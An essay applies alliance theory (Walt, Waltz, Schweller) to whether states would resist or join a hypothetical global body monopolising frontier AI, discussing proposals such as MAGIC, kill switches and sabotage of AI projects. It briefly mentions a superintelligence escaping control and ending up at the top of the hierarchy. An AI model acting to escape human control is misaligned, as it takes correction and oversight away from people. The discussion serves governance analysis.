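# Whether states would resist or join a global body that controls frontier AI

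## What the authority would be and how states could respond

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. Private companies, most of them American, build these systems today, and governments increasingly treat them as a source of national power. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that one international body hold the most capable AI and stop everyone else from building it. No government has yet had to decide whether to accept such a body, but political scientists have for decades studied the similar problem of how states behave when one power becomes much stronger than the rest. Some find that states usually combine against a power they fear, while others find that states often side with it. Many governments have also tried to avoid choosing a side.

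The argument for a single body begins with the dangers of competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is about a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, might follow soon after. A country that races may lose, the race may start a war, and the winner may lose control of the AI it has built. War is a risk because AI is hard to count and each side could misjudge the balance of power or fear that it is about to shift. According to the paper, a state that did keep control could move world politics from anarchy, in which no government stands above the states, to hierarchy.

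*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions that motivate the race. If superintelligence would let its first owner defeat every other military, then rivals have good reason to attack the project before it finishes, and a system that powerful would also be the most dangerous to lose control of. On this account, each state would prefer that nobody raced and races only because it expects the others to, so these states need a way to check on one another.

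Checking does not require ownership, though, so the case for a monopoly needs a further argument. The research organisation Forethought gives one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A project without close competitors could slow down or pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. It could also more easily protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from theft. If several governments shared the project, no single country would control superintelligence. Forethought holds this view tentatively and lists the project's drawbacks: slow decisions, less innovation, and a great deal of power in one place.

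### Designs for an authority

The designs that give the authority the least power are modeled on nuclear regulation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities and sets standards, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 strengthened its role. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a proposal for the United States and China to negotiate an AI counterpart under the United Nations by 2028. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor and certify each country's rules for frontier AI. To give the agency some leverage, a "Secure Chips Agreement" would deny advanced chips to any state without a certificate. Companies and states would continue to build AI, and the agency would own none of it.

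The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. It would cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, and restrict certain kinds of research. A technical body would verify compliance. An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would oversee that body. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The Director-General could change the limits immediately if delay posed a security risk. The authority could stop others from building frontier AI but would not have any itself.

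A body that held the computing power itself would have more control than one that only carried out inspections. Frontier models need very large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical and fairly easy to detect. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that probably about 30 actors in the world could assemble enough of them. A body that held most of these chips could decide who trained which models. A footnote in the paper sketches something similar, a "compute bank" that outsiders would use remotely while its operators monitored what they did. Holding most of the world's chips would give the body less control as programmers found ways to get the same ability from less computation, because a rival would then need fewer chips.

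The main proposal of Hausenloy and colleagues is a single shared project. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, MAGIC for short, would be the only institution in the world with permission to develop advanced AI. It would work in one highly secure facility, or in a network of fewer than ten laboratories, and would expand its systems' abilities only after showing that the existing ones were safe. Everyone else would face a moratorium on training runs above a set amount of computation, for which they suggested 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations at the time, with a lower limit later as methods improved. The members would enforce the moratorium at home:

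- Each government would require the cloud-computing companies in its territory to block any run above the limit, and members would verify one another's enforcement.
- Members would deny chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out, and to members that broke the rules.

Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before, and all signatories would share the benefits of the consortium's research. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a global cap on computing power. It also argues that the consortium would provide democratic oversight of a dangerous technology that companies now compete to develop.

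Hausenloy and his co-authors leave political feasibility aside, and the precedents they cite do little to show that states would accept such a body. In the Montreal Protocol, states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but they already had a substitute and did not give any organisation sole possession of anything. The CERN physics laboratory near Geneva has the world's largest particle collider because colliders are expensive, and no treaty forbids states from building a rival.

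Forethought instead starts from what is feasible and proposes a smaller club with a dominant member. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that owned a global network of communications satellites. Forethought had put forward this model the year before in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries that matter to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could buy in later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. A country that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would count as "in good standing" and receive some of the benefits, while one that refused to stop would lose all AI-related trade.

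None of the strong designs exists as of December 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals for controlling computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation. It notes that they rely on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, raises the possibility of a patchwork of overlapping institutions, which scholars call a regime complex, instead of a single body.

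The case considered here is therefore hypothetical. From here on, *the authority* means a global body that holds the most capable AI and can stop others from building it. MAGIC is the closest proposal, but Hausenloy and his co-authors only hope that its controls would work, while this definition assumes that they do. A body that could not stop anyone would give states little to resist and little reason to join.

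### Balancing and bandwagoning

In the study of alliances, power means capabilities: wealth, population, armed force, and the political cohesion to use them. The American political scientist Stephen Walt distinguished power from threat in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states respond to threat, which depends on another state's power but also on its distance, its capacity to attack, and what others believe about its intentions. Canada, for example, has long lived beside a far stronger neighbour without seeking allies against it. Walt uses "alliance" broadly to mean any formal or informal arrangement for security cooperation between sovereign states.

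Balancing means acting to offset a power or a threat. *Grand Strategy* (Defense Priorities, 2024) distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own capabilities, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances. Against the authority, internal balancing might be a secret national AI programme, and external balancing might be a group of states pooling their chips and engineers in a rival project.

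Bandwagoning is harder to define, because the two scholars who did most to establish the term used it differently. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz introduced it to describe how states ally. He used bandwagoning to mean joining the stronger coalition and balancing to mean joining the weaker one. For Walt, a state balances when it allies against the main threat and bandwagons when it aligns with the source of danger. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Schweller compares the two definitions, objects that Walt's comes close to surrender, and offers a third based on the hope of gain.

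The Western alliance of the Cold War shows that Waltz's and Walt's definitions can classify the same choice in opposite ways. Walt estimated that the United States and its allies together had considerably greater capabilities than the Soviet Union and its allies. A European state that sided with Washington was therefore joining the stronger coalition, which is bandwagoning in Waltz's sense. But it joined because it feared the Soviet Union, which makes it a clear case of balancing for Walt.

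Waltz's and Walt's definitions of bandwagoning would differ even more when applied to the authority. Since the authority would have the best AI by definition, every state that joined could count as a bandwagoner in Waltz's sense, whatever its reasons. In Walt's sense, a government that joined because it feared the authority would be bandwagoning, but one that joined because it feared a hostile neighbour's secret AI programme would be balancing against the neighbour. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself end up at the top of the hierarchy. A state could join the authority mainly to prevent that, a motive that fits neither scheme well because Waltz and Walt were writing about dangers from other states.

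Governments also have options besides joining the authority or resisting it outright. A state may leave resistance to others (buck-passing), cooperate while keeping the means to oppose the authority later (hedging), or obstruct it through diplomacy and law (soft balancing).

### An authority with members

The dominant powers in this literature are states, such as Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and the two Cold War superpowers. Each had its own territory, army and government. Other states could ally with it or against it, and some allies had real influence over its decisions, but none had a formal share of control over it.

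The authority would depend on its members for nearly everything. They would provide the chips, electricity, engineers and land for its data centres, and under MAGIC they would also do the policing. In return they would have a say in how it was run. A state could therefore help run the authority, be subject to its rules and oppose it at the same time.

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major questions, such as which goals and values the AI should have, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need a two-thirds majority of votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four of the others could block a decision, as could the United States alone. The United States would also accept the same ban on outside training as the other members.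 The plan treats the United States as the member most likely to defect. Half of the data centres would be there, and the fear is that its government would seize them once AGI existed. Leaders of all the founding states would therefore have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and decrypting them would require six founders to agree.

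This arrangement fits badly with Walt's picture of bandwagoning. In a later passage that Schweller quotes, Walt describes an unequal exchange in which the vulnerable state makes the larger concessions and "accepts a subordinate role". Under a body like MAGIC, the stronger state could make the larger concessions. A country with no frontier AI companies would give up very little by banning frontier training, at most an option it could hardly have afforded, while the United States would be closing down or handing over the leading part of a major industry. Joining with a vote therefore differs from submitting, and a government could sensibly join while refusing to submit.

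A state's voting power would determine how much joining differs from the subordinate role Walt describes. Under the 2025 draft treaty, the United States and China would each begin with a veto, while every other party would accept limits on its AI programme without a seat on the council that sets policy. For Brazil or Nigeria, joining on those terms would be much closer to Walt's subordinate role. The smaller founders in Forethought's proposal would have more influence, but only on major questions and only if enough of them voted together.

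A member's vote may also count for less over time. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Whoever governed the project would decide what its AI systems were used for, and if those systems improved quickly enough, the project could soon disarm other militaries or prevent anyone else from catching up. They think this is possible rather than certain, and it depends on how fast progress is and how much the project still needs from outsiders. If they are right, a member has the most influence before the authority has its most powerful systems, while the authority still needs that member's chips and consent. A state that joined as a part-owner could be governed by the authority some years later without having agreed to any change in the rules.

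Membership also gives states more ways to resist. When a dominant state alarms its neighbours, they arm themselves or look for allies. A member of the authority could do the same, but it could also refuse its consent on a major decision, withhold chips or use a kill switch. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that a multilateral project would be harder to resist from outside than one country's project, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer potential adversaries. The states best able to oppose the authority might therefore be its founders.

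## The view that states would resist

Rulers who set out to dominate others have often expected resistance to collapse after their first victories. Schweller quotes Napoleon's 1794 forecast that Spain and Italy would fall of their own accord once France had overwhelmed Germany. American officials in the Cold War held a defensive version of this belief, worrying that allies would drift toward Moscow whenever the United States looked weak. In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt argued that such beliefs exaggerate the attraction of strength. Napoleon's reasoning implies that the authority would need only to look unbeatable, but if Walt was right, that could make enemies for it.

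In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), Walt had already given two reasons to expect resistance. The first is survival, since a state that lets a power that could dominate it grow may later be unable to stop that power. If it allies with the strongest power, it must trust that power's "continued benevolence", so it is safer with partners that could not dominate it. The second is influence, since the weaker side needs help more and a newcomer therefore counts for more there. Waltz had made a similar argument in 1979, but on the condition that the weaker side can become strong enough to deter an attack. Walt quotes this condition in *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988).

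Both reasons apply to the authority. Its purpose would be to stop anyone else from catching up, so a government that shut down its own programme and waited to see how the authority behaved could lose most of its means of objecting. The Netherlands, whose machines the chip industry depends on, might also have more influence in a rival project. Under Forethought's plan it would be a junior partner of the United States, but a rival project might be unable to start without Dutch machines, and its leaders would then have to listen to the Dutch. A country with no chips, engineers or money to offer would gain little influence on either side.

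### Threat and power

Walt's balance-of-threat theory holds that states judge threats by aggregate power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. Walt added the last three because power alone predicts the wrong alliances. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet Western Europe allied with the Americans. The world wars show a similar mismatch. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia controlled 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary, and the share opposing Germany rose to 51.7% after Russia left the war and the United States entered it. In the Second World War, American, British and Soviet defence spending exceeded Germany's by roughly 4.5 to 1. Walt argues that Germany was weaker than its enemies but more dangerous. The wartime figures are weaker evidence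 than the 1950 figures because they compare whole coalitions, and Germany may still have been the strongest single power on the continent when its neighbours began to ally against it.

The authority would by definition have the strongest AI, so if power alone provoked balancing, states would resist almost automatically. Under Walt's theory, however, a dominant body that seemed distant and harmless enough might attract allies, as the United States did after 1945.

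Some states give in to a threatening power, or "bandwagon", instead of balancing by allying against it. Slantchev (2001), in a summary of *The Origins of Alliances*, lists three conditions under which Walt expects bandwagoning: the state is too weak to add much to a defensive coalition but could still anger the threatening power, it has no allies available, or the outcome of a war already looks certain. Balancing is therefore usual in peacetime and early in a war, when the threatening power might still be deterred or defeated. Walt also expected that where attack seemed easier than defence, great powers would balance more vigorously and weak states would give in more often.

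The authority's founders could bring about the second condition themselves. Each country that joins leaves those outside with one fewer potential ally, so a government that would have resisted as part of a large group may give in once the group shrinks. The third condition would hold if the authority's lead looked insurmountable.

### How Walt tested the theory

Walt surveyed alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, whereas earlier writers had mostly illustrated their claims with examples. He compared threats with three other possible causes of alliance: shared ideology, foreign aid, and interference in another country's politics. He found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning and that external threats were the most frequent cause of alliances. Schweller objects that Walt concentrated on states that respond to threats and overlooked the alliance choices of states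 that pose them.

Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser is the recurring example. In 1955 Iraq sought regional leadership through the Baghdad Pact, a defence treaty with Turkey, Pakistan, Iran and Britain. Syria and Saudi Arabia feared the pact and sided with Egypt. Nasser's success then made Egypt a greater threat to its neighbours than Iraq, and by 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan, with American encouragement, had switched from Egypt's side to Iraq's. When Egypt and Syria merged in 1958 as the United Arab Republic, Jordan and Iraq responded by forming their own union. The first effective Arab alliance against Israel came only in 1973, after Nasser had died and Egypt had given up its bid for dominance. Jordan is also an exception that fits Walt's first condition, because it was vulnerable and Nasser had earlier used nationalist feeling to intimidate it into following him.

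Walt's findings on ideology may matter more for a body with members than these shifting alliances do. Pan-Arabism called for Arab states to unite under one leadership, and Walt found that it divided the governments that professed it. Syria joined a union with Egypt, which a military coup in Damascus ended three years later. Monarchies could share an ideology without threatening one another, and so could liberal states, because neither ideology required them to obey a common leader. Governments with similar systems allied most readily when they felt fairly secure and the common cause did not require them to give up sovereignty. The authority would require its members to give up sovereignty, at least over frontier AI, so they could all agree that AI was dangerous and still quarrel over who should control it.

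The Middle Eastern states could seek support from a superpower, an advantage that opponents of the authority might lack. Egypt could turn to the Soviet Union for arms, and Saudi Arabia and Jordan could turn to the United States. Snyder (1991), in *Alliances, Balance, and Stability*, notes that Walt himself acknowledged that the presence of two superpowers shaped his results, since the region's governments preferred a superpower's support to help from their neighbours. Opponents of a global authority would have a comparable protector only if at least one very strong state stayed outside it.

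Walt's 1988 article extends the test to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and finds that threat explains their alliances better than either the balance of power or the attraction of the stronger side. Iran in 1946 is a demanding case because it was a weak country with a hostile superpower on its border. Soviet troops had stayed in northern Iran after American and British forces left, and separatist governments held Azerbaijan and the Kurdish areas. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried conciliation. He agreed to an oil concession on the condition that Soviet troops withdraw completely, and in August he invited three members of the communist Tudeh Party into the cabinet.

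Qavam gained little from conciliation. In August and September he and the Shah repeatedly asked the American ambassador what concrete help Iran could expect, and received cautious answers. In October the Shah ordered Qavam to remove the Tudeh ministers anyway. Washington did not announce a sale of military equipment, worth several million dollars, until 28 October, and the two men then went ahead with plans to retake Azerbaijan. Walt concludes that Iran's wish to balance owed little to American promises. Several historians give more weight to the ambassador, who in October was privately urging both men to act. On either reading, a weak government first tried to appease a powerful neighbour and turned against it within months. A small state's early cooperation with the authority might be just as temporary.

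### The four sources applied to the authority

The authority would have no population to tax and perhaps no army. Its aggregate power would consist mainly of its AI systems, the chips they ran on, and whatever its members placed at its disposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI agents able to do skilled work turn capital into labour. A country's strength would then depend on how capable its AI was and how many chips it had to run it on. If so, the authority could have a great deal of power, though that power would be narrow at first and would broaden as its systems improved.

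Proximity is harder to apply, because the authority would act largely through computer networks. A cyberattack reaches Chile about as quickly as Canada, so in one sense every connected country would be the authority's neighbour. But proximity also leads to quarrels over borders and territory, which the authority would not have. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) shows how much this can matter. Over the last five centuries, European states frequently formed coalitions against the leading power on the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. When power at sea was more concentrated, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller, and alliances on the leader's side were more numerous and larger. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers wanted access to markets more than they wanted other great powers' territory.

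The authority would have as little use for anyone's land as those sea powers did, but it would decide what other countries could build in their own data centres. How close it felt to a country would therefore depend less on distance than on how much of that country's industry it had reason to forbid. Uruguay, which has no frontier training to give up, might regard it much as it regards a distant navy, while China would face its restrictions at home. Many governments might also have more pressing worries. Walt found that Middle Eastern states cared little about the balance between the superpowers and a great deal about one another.

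By definition, the authority would have some offensive capability, since it must be able to stop a state that refuses to stop. How threatening states found this would depend on what else the same AI could do. Hendrycks and colleagues list possibilities such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or systems that locate the missile submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear powers hide so that they can retaliate after an attack. An authority able to find every concealed data centre could probably find many other things that states hide. That would alarm nuclear powers in particular, because they could lose their deterrent as well as an industry.

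Perceived intentions leave the most room for disagreement. Walt thought that Moscow's support for world revolution made the Soviet Union look aggressive whatever else it did. The authority's founding treaty would presumably declare peaceful aims, but also an intention to end every competing programme. A government without such a programme could believe the declaration, but one that had spent heavily on frontier AI would see a plan to take its programme away. It would also have to trust later officials, under different member governments, to keep to the original purpose.

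### Sabotage before the authority is ready

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts more violent resistance. It argues that if a state builds dominant AI and loses control of it, every country is in danger, and if the state keeps control, it can impose its will on the others. Because both outcomes threaten their survival, other powers will spy on the project and covertly interfere with it before it is finished. If that fails, they may attack it openly, through computer networks or, in the extreme case, with weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and argue that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

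They think defence would be very difficult. Burying data centres could make construction take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and the finished site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They argue that a government that understood this would not attempt a monopoly.

This is an extreme version of Walt's argument about curbing a potential master, except that it requires only one capable rival that finds the risk unacceptable, not an alliance. History only partly supports the prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Nobody acted on either idea, and both countries built their weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the computer worm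 Stuxnet, which did reach Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, but enrichment continued afterwards.

They say little about shared projects. They class an international consortium as a less-cited variant of the monopoly strategy and compare it to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. Their criticism is of a purely American project, and only part of it applies to the authority. An AI that escaped control would endanger everyone no matter who owned it, although the authority's members could inspect the work and vote to stop it. If it stayed under control, it would mainly threaten states that had no share in controlling it.

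Whether states would resist therefore depends largely on who the members are. If the United States and China both belonged and held vetoes, the two governments best able to wreck the project could also stop it by voting. Under Forethought's plan, though, China would begin outside. To Beijing, a body with an American voting majority and eight friendly governments as partners would look much like the American project that Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to attack. An attacker might face retaliation from every member of a shared project instead of from one country. But a project with staff from many countries would be easier to sabotage from within, and a disaffected member would already have people there.

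In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that sabotage on this scale is a credible threat. Mazarr works at the American research organisation RAND and had criticised the theory earlier with two colleagues there. They argue that, without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Neither could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold for striking. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. Two governments that adopted the doctrine would also watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, and one of them might start a war by mistake.

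Two of these objections are weaker when the target is the authority. MAGIC would concentrate frontier work in a few laboratories, so an attacker would face a handful of targets instead of hundreds. The threshold would also be easier to identify. States would probably found the authority by public treaty and set a date for outside training to stop, so a government that wanted to prevent the monopoly would know roughly how long it had.

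Mazarr disagrees more broadly about the pace of change, expecting superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields. Years would pass before a scientific advance became a product or a weapon, so no single moment would give one side complete dominance or the other a compelling reason to attack. According to Mazarr, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and consider the use of AI across the economy at least as important as having the best model. Mazarr concedes that a government expecting a sudden loss of power might still lash out. But slow progress would not remove the incentive to balance, and it would give states that feared the authority more time to build up their own AI or find partners.

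As an alternative to mutual threats, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its systems harder to destroy by hiding, dispersing and reinforcing them. MAGIC could accept the first proposal fairly easily, but dispersing its laboratories would make them harder to guard and supervise.

### Slow democracies and leaders with enemies at home

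Europe in the 1930s should have been an easy case for Walt's thesis, because Germany was powerful, rearming and close to its victims. Robert Kaufman, one of the critics Schweller summarises, argues that Hitler had also given ample warning of his direction. Britain and France still tried appeasement first. Kaufman blames the constraints of democratic politics, which he says delay balancing and make it less effective. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions had been ambiguous before the Munich agreement of September 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after Germany occupied Prague in March 1939. Schweller finds this convincing. Snyder judges that the diplomacy of the 1930s does not support Walt's thesis, though the decade was hardly typical. Walt himself counts the Nazi-Soviet pact and several East European alignments with Germany as bandwagoning.

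Even if Walt is right about why the democracies were slow, a similar delay could cause resistance against the authority to fail. Germany's enemies could start late and still win because together they had far greater resources. A coalition against the authority that started a few years late might be unable to catch up with the authority's AI. The warning signs would probably be less clear, too. The occupation of Prague settled the argument about Hitler, but the authority might go years without doing anything more alarming than inspecting data centres.

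Other critics argue that Walt neglects the threats rulers face at home. Deborah Larson argues that states in similar positions behave in opposite ways because some rulers are more secure at home than others. An insecure regime may side with a threatening great power because this can end foreign-backed subversion, weaken domestic rivals and bring in economic aid. Steven David makes a related argument about the Third World, where leaders who lose power may be killed. Such leaders practise what he calls omnibalancing, weighing domestic and foreign enemies together and appeasing the lesser ones to resist the worst. His examples include Egypt's turn to the United States and Ethiopia's to the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

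Walt can answer both objections. Political cohesion is part of his measure of power, so a state with an illegitimate government or feeble institutions counts as weak, and he expects weak states to bandwagon more often. A ruler who appeases a lesser enemy to survive a greater one is still balancing against the most dangerous threat. Schweller adds that Walt's survey covered Third World states more thoroughly than any of his critics had, and that none of those critics had proposed a comprehensive theory to replace his.

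These answers protect the theory but narrow what it predicts about the authority. If fragile governments count as weak states, Walt's case for resistance applies mainly to countries that have stable institutions and could contribute to an opposing coalition. If domestic enemies count as threats, a government's choice may depend on whom the authority would help. A president who feared a coup more than any foreign power might welcome the authority's inspectors if they came with help staying in office. By Walt's reasoning, that president would be balancing against the domestic threat.

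## The view that states would join

A president who admits the authority's inspectors to guard against a coup is acting out of fear. But governments also side with stronger powers when little threatens them, because they want territory, money or status that those powers can help them get. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* builds a theory of alliances on this motive, which Walt's work mostly leaves out. The theory gives many states a reason to join the authority.

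### Joining for gain

Schweller thinks states balance and bandwagon for different reasons, whereas Walt and most of his critics treated both as ways to gain security. A state balances to avoid losing what it has, and because this requires heavy sacrifices, most states do it only when a serious threat forces them to. A state usually bandwagons to gain something it lacks. Following a winner rarely requires much sacrifice, so an opportunity is enough to prompt it.

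If so, Walt's choice of cases affects his result, because every state in the regions he surveyed faced a significant external threat throughout. Schweller borrows the political scientist Arnold Wolfers's image of a burning house, where nearly everyone runs for the exit whatever they would have preferred to do. A survey of threatened states shows how states behave under threat but misses most of those that ally for profit. Walt named the spoils of victory as one motive for bandwagoning and gave Mussolini's attack on France as an example. But Italy did not attack France mainly to be safe from Germany, so the example fits poorly into a theory about responses to threats.

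Waltz's claim that states care first about keeping their position is similarly limited, because it describes satisfied states. Dissatisfied states may dislike the balance of power itself. In 1940 the British ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, urged Stalin to help restore the European balance against Germany. Stalin replied that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would work to prevent its return. From cases like this, Schweller concludes that states choose partners mainly by whether their political goals are compatible, and less by power or threat.

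The evidence is weaker on how often states join for gain. Schweller collects examples from five centuries but, unlike Walt, does not count alliances across a whole region. His examples show that states often join for gain, but not that they do so more often than they resist. Walt also directly tested one kind of gain, superpower aid, and found that by itself it had little effect on alliances in the Middle East.

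### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

Schweller predicts which states will follow a rising power by comparing how much each would sacrifice to gain what it wants (*x*) with how much it would sacrifice to keep what it has (*y*). A state's interest is *x* − *y*, which is negative for a status-quo state and positive for a revisionist one. The numbers below, on a scale of 0 to 10, are illustrative.

| Kind of state | *x* | *y* | *x* − *y* | Expected behaviour |
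|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 2 | 9 | −7 | Balances, or leaves others to do it |
| Lamb | 1 | 2 | −1 | Appeases, follows a trend or keeps its distance |
| Jackal | 6 | 4 | +2 | Follows a stronger state to share its gains |
| Wolf | 9 | 1 | +8 | Expands recklessly and attracts followers |

Lions are satisfied great powers, which usually built the existing order and benefit most from it. Lambs will sacrifice little for any goal, often because they are weak or internally divided. Schweller counts France in the 1930s as a lamb, so a state's size alone does not determine its type. Jackals want more than they have but are cautious because they value what they already hold. Wolves find their situation intolerable and will risk destruction to change it.

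Subtracting *y* from *x* hides how large the two numbers are. A state with an *x* of 8 and a *y* of 9 scores −1, like the lamb, but it would fight hard both to expand and to defend itself. A large country determined to protect and enlarge its AI industry would be very difficult to bring into the authority, while a country with the same score but no strong feelings about AI might sign whatever its neighbours signed.

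### How a bandwagon gathers followers

Schweller describes four forms of bandwagoning. In the jackal form, a lesser revisionist state follows a stronger one to share in its gains. Hungary received parts of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and 1939 and pledged its support to Germany in exchange. A leader that could win without such followers may still reward them to keep them out of the opposing coalition. The followers may use their gains to grow strong enough to resist the leader later.

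States pile on when the outcome of a war is already clear, either to share in the victory or to avoid punishment for having stayed out. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February 1945, because the Allies had decided that any country still outside the war on 1 March could not attend the conference to organise the United Nations. The authority's founders could likewise offer better terms to states that join before a fixed date.

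States may also follow what looks like the wave of the future. Many poorer countries were attracted to communism because it seemed to have worked for the Soviet Union and China, and Schweller credits the Sputnik satellite with winning over more of them than Soviet military pressure could. This kind of support depends on continued success. The same process worked in reverse in 1989, when one East European country after another abandoned communism.

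The last form is contagion, in which one country's decision leads its neighbours to make the same one. Soon after the 1993 accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, Schweller noted reports that Jordan, Syria and Lebanon wanted similar agreements. Jordan signed a peace treaty in 1994, but Syria and Lebanon did not, so contagion can stop after one neighbour follows.

### Rewards from Louis XIV and Napoleon

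Louis XIV of France bought much of his support. Before attacking the Dutch Republic in 1672, he won over or neutralised almost every power that had earlier opposed him. Charles II of England agreed to join the attack in return for £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary. Sweden abandoned an alliance against France, and subsidies brought in several German princes. The Austrian emperor Leopold I, who had secretly agreed with Louis in 1668 to divide the Spanish empire, promised to stay neutral. Allies like these stayed loyal about as long as France seemed likely to win. When Louis began to lose the War of the Spanish Succession, Portugal and Savoy changed sides to make gains at Spain's expense.

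Napoleon enlarged Bavaria, Baden, Württemberg and Hesse-Darmstadt at the expense of smaller German states, and the four willingly joined his Confederation of the Rhine in 1806. The next year, after beating the Russian army at Friedland, he offered Tsar Alexander I a frontier on the Vistula and control of Finland and European Turkey, and Alexander accepted. When France fought Austria in 1809, Alexander could have tipped the balance against Napoleon but chose not to. Profit was only part of the reason for the alliance, though. Napoleon also used his victory to force it, so Walt could fairly describe the tsar as giving in to a threat.

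Prussia wanted to join too. Its foreign minister proposed a three-way alliance with France and Russia against England, but Napoleon refused, took a third of Prussia's territory and left French troops in the rest. In 1813 Prussia and Austria joined Britain and Russia in the coalition that defeated France, and by February 1814 the coalition's forces were twice the size of Napoleon's. Schweller argues that this coalition would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his own allies and neutral states. Russia, Prussia, Spain and Austria had all tried to accommodate him, but he repeatedly made that impossible.

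Rosecrance and Lo (1996) also argue in *Balancing, Stability, and War* that states did not balance against Napoleon, although he was as great a danger as the Soviet Union later was. *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (2001), a reply to this literature, studies coalitions over the whole period from 1792 to 1815. Napoleon's attacks on his allies may also not have been an avoidable mistake, because a ruler who wants to master a continent may be the kind who turns on partners once they are no longer useful. In that case, the states that followed him misjudged the risk from the beginning, and Walt's warning about relying on a strong ally's goodwill would apply to them.

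### Revisionist to some, attractive to others

In Schweller's scheme, a revisionist power wants to overturn the existing distribution of benefits and will use force to do it. The authority would not seek land, and its founders would probably rely on treaties and trade restrictions before force, but it would still take away the leading states' advantage in AI. Those states benefit from the present order and, like Schweller's lions, would accept heavy losses to keep their position. They would therefore regard the authority as revisionist, even if its charter were peaceful.

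Most countries have no lead in frontier AI to lose. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes the choice they face. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can restrict the service, withhold its best models or impose bad terms. If they limit their use of these systems to stay independent, they may fall behind economically and militarily. A government in this position has little reason to defend the current order and could welcome a global body that shared the leading countries' advantage. It might equally prefer a rival project, as the same work argues that mid-sized economies have enough AI resources to challenge the status quo if they combine them.

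Some states already trade independence for access to AI. According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the United Arab Emirates gave up its hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and heavy investment. The country, which was the first international partner in the American data-centre initiative Stargate, negotiated from a strong position because it had capital and energy that the Americans wanted. This supports the claim that states align for gain in AI as well as in war, although the Emirates aligned with one leading state, not with a body that would take the lead away from that state.

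The authority could also reward its followers more easily than Louis and Napoleon could. Napoleon could not give the same province to both Bavaria and Baden, but many countries can use the same AI model, although they would still have to divide the computing power that runs it. The authority could therefore reward more states without making them compete as directly for the rewards.

The authority's appeal would depend on how much of the lead it actually transferred to other states. Forethought's plan gives the United States a majority of votes, which makes American resistance less likely because the country would lose less, but it also leaves other countries with less to gain. A body with equal votes would attract countries without frontier AI more strongly, but countries that have it would object more.

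Once founded, the authority would be the status quo. Members that valued their share would have reason to defend it, and a state that wanted its own frontier AI would become a revisionist, a state that wants to change the existing order. Schweller expects an order to be stable when the states that want to keep it are much stronger than those that want to change it. The former AI leaders would be among the strongest states whichever side they took, so the authority's survival would depend heavily on whether they came to value their membership more than the lead they had given up.

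### Following the likely winner

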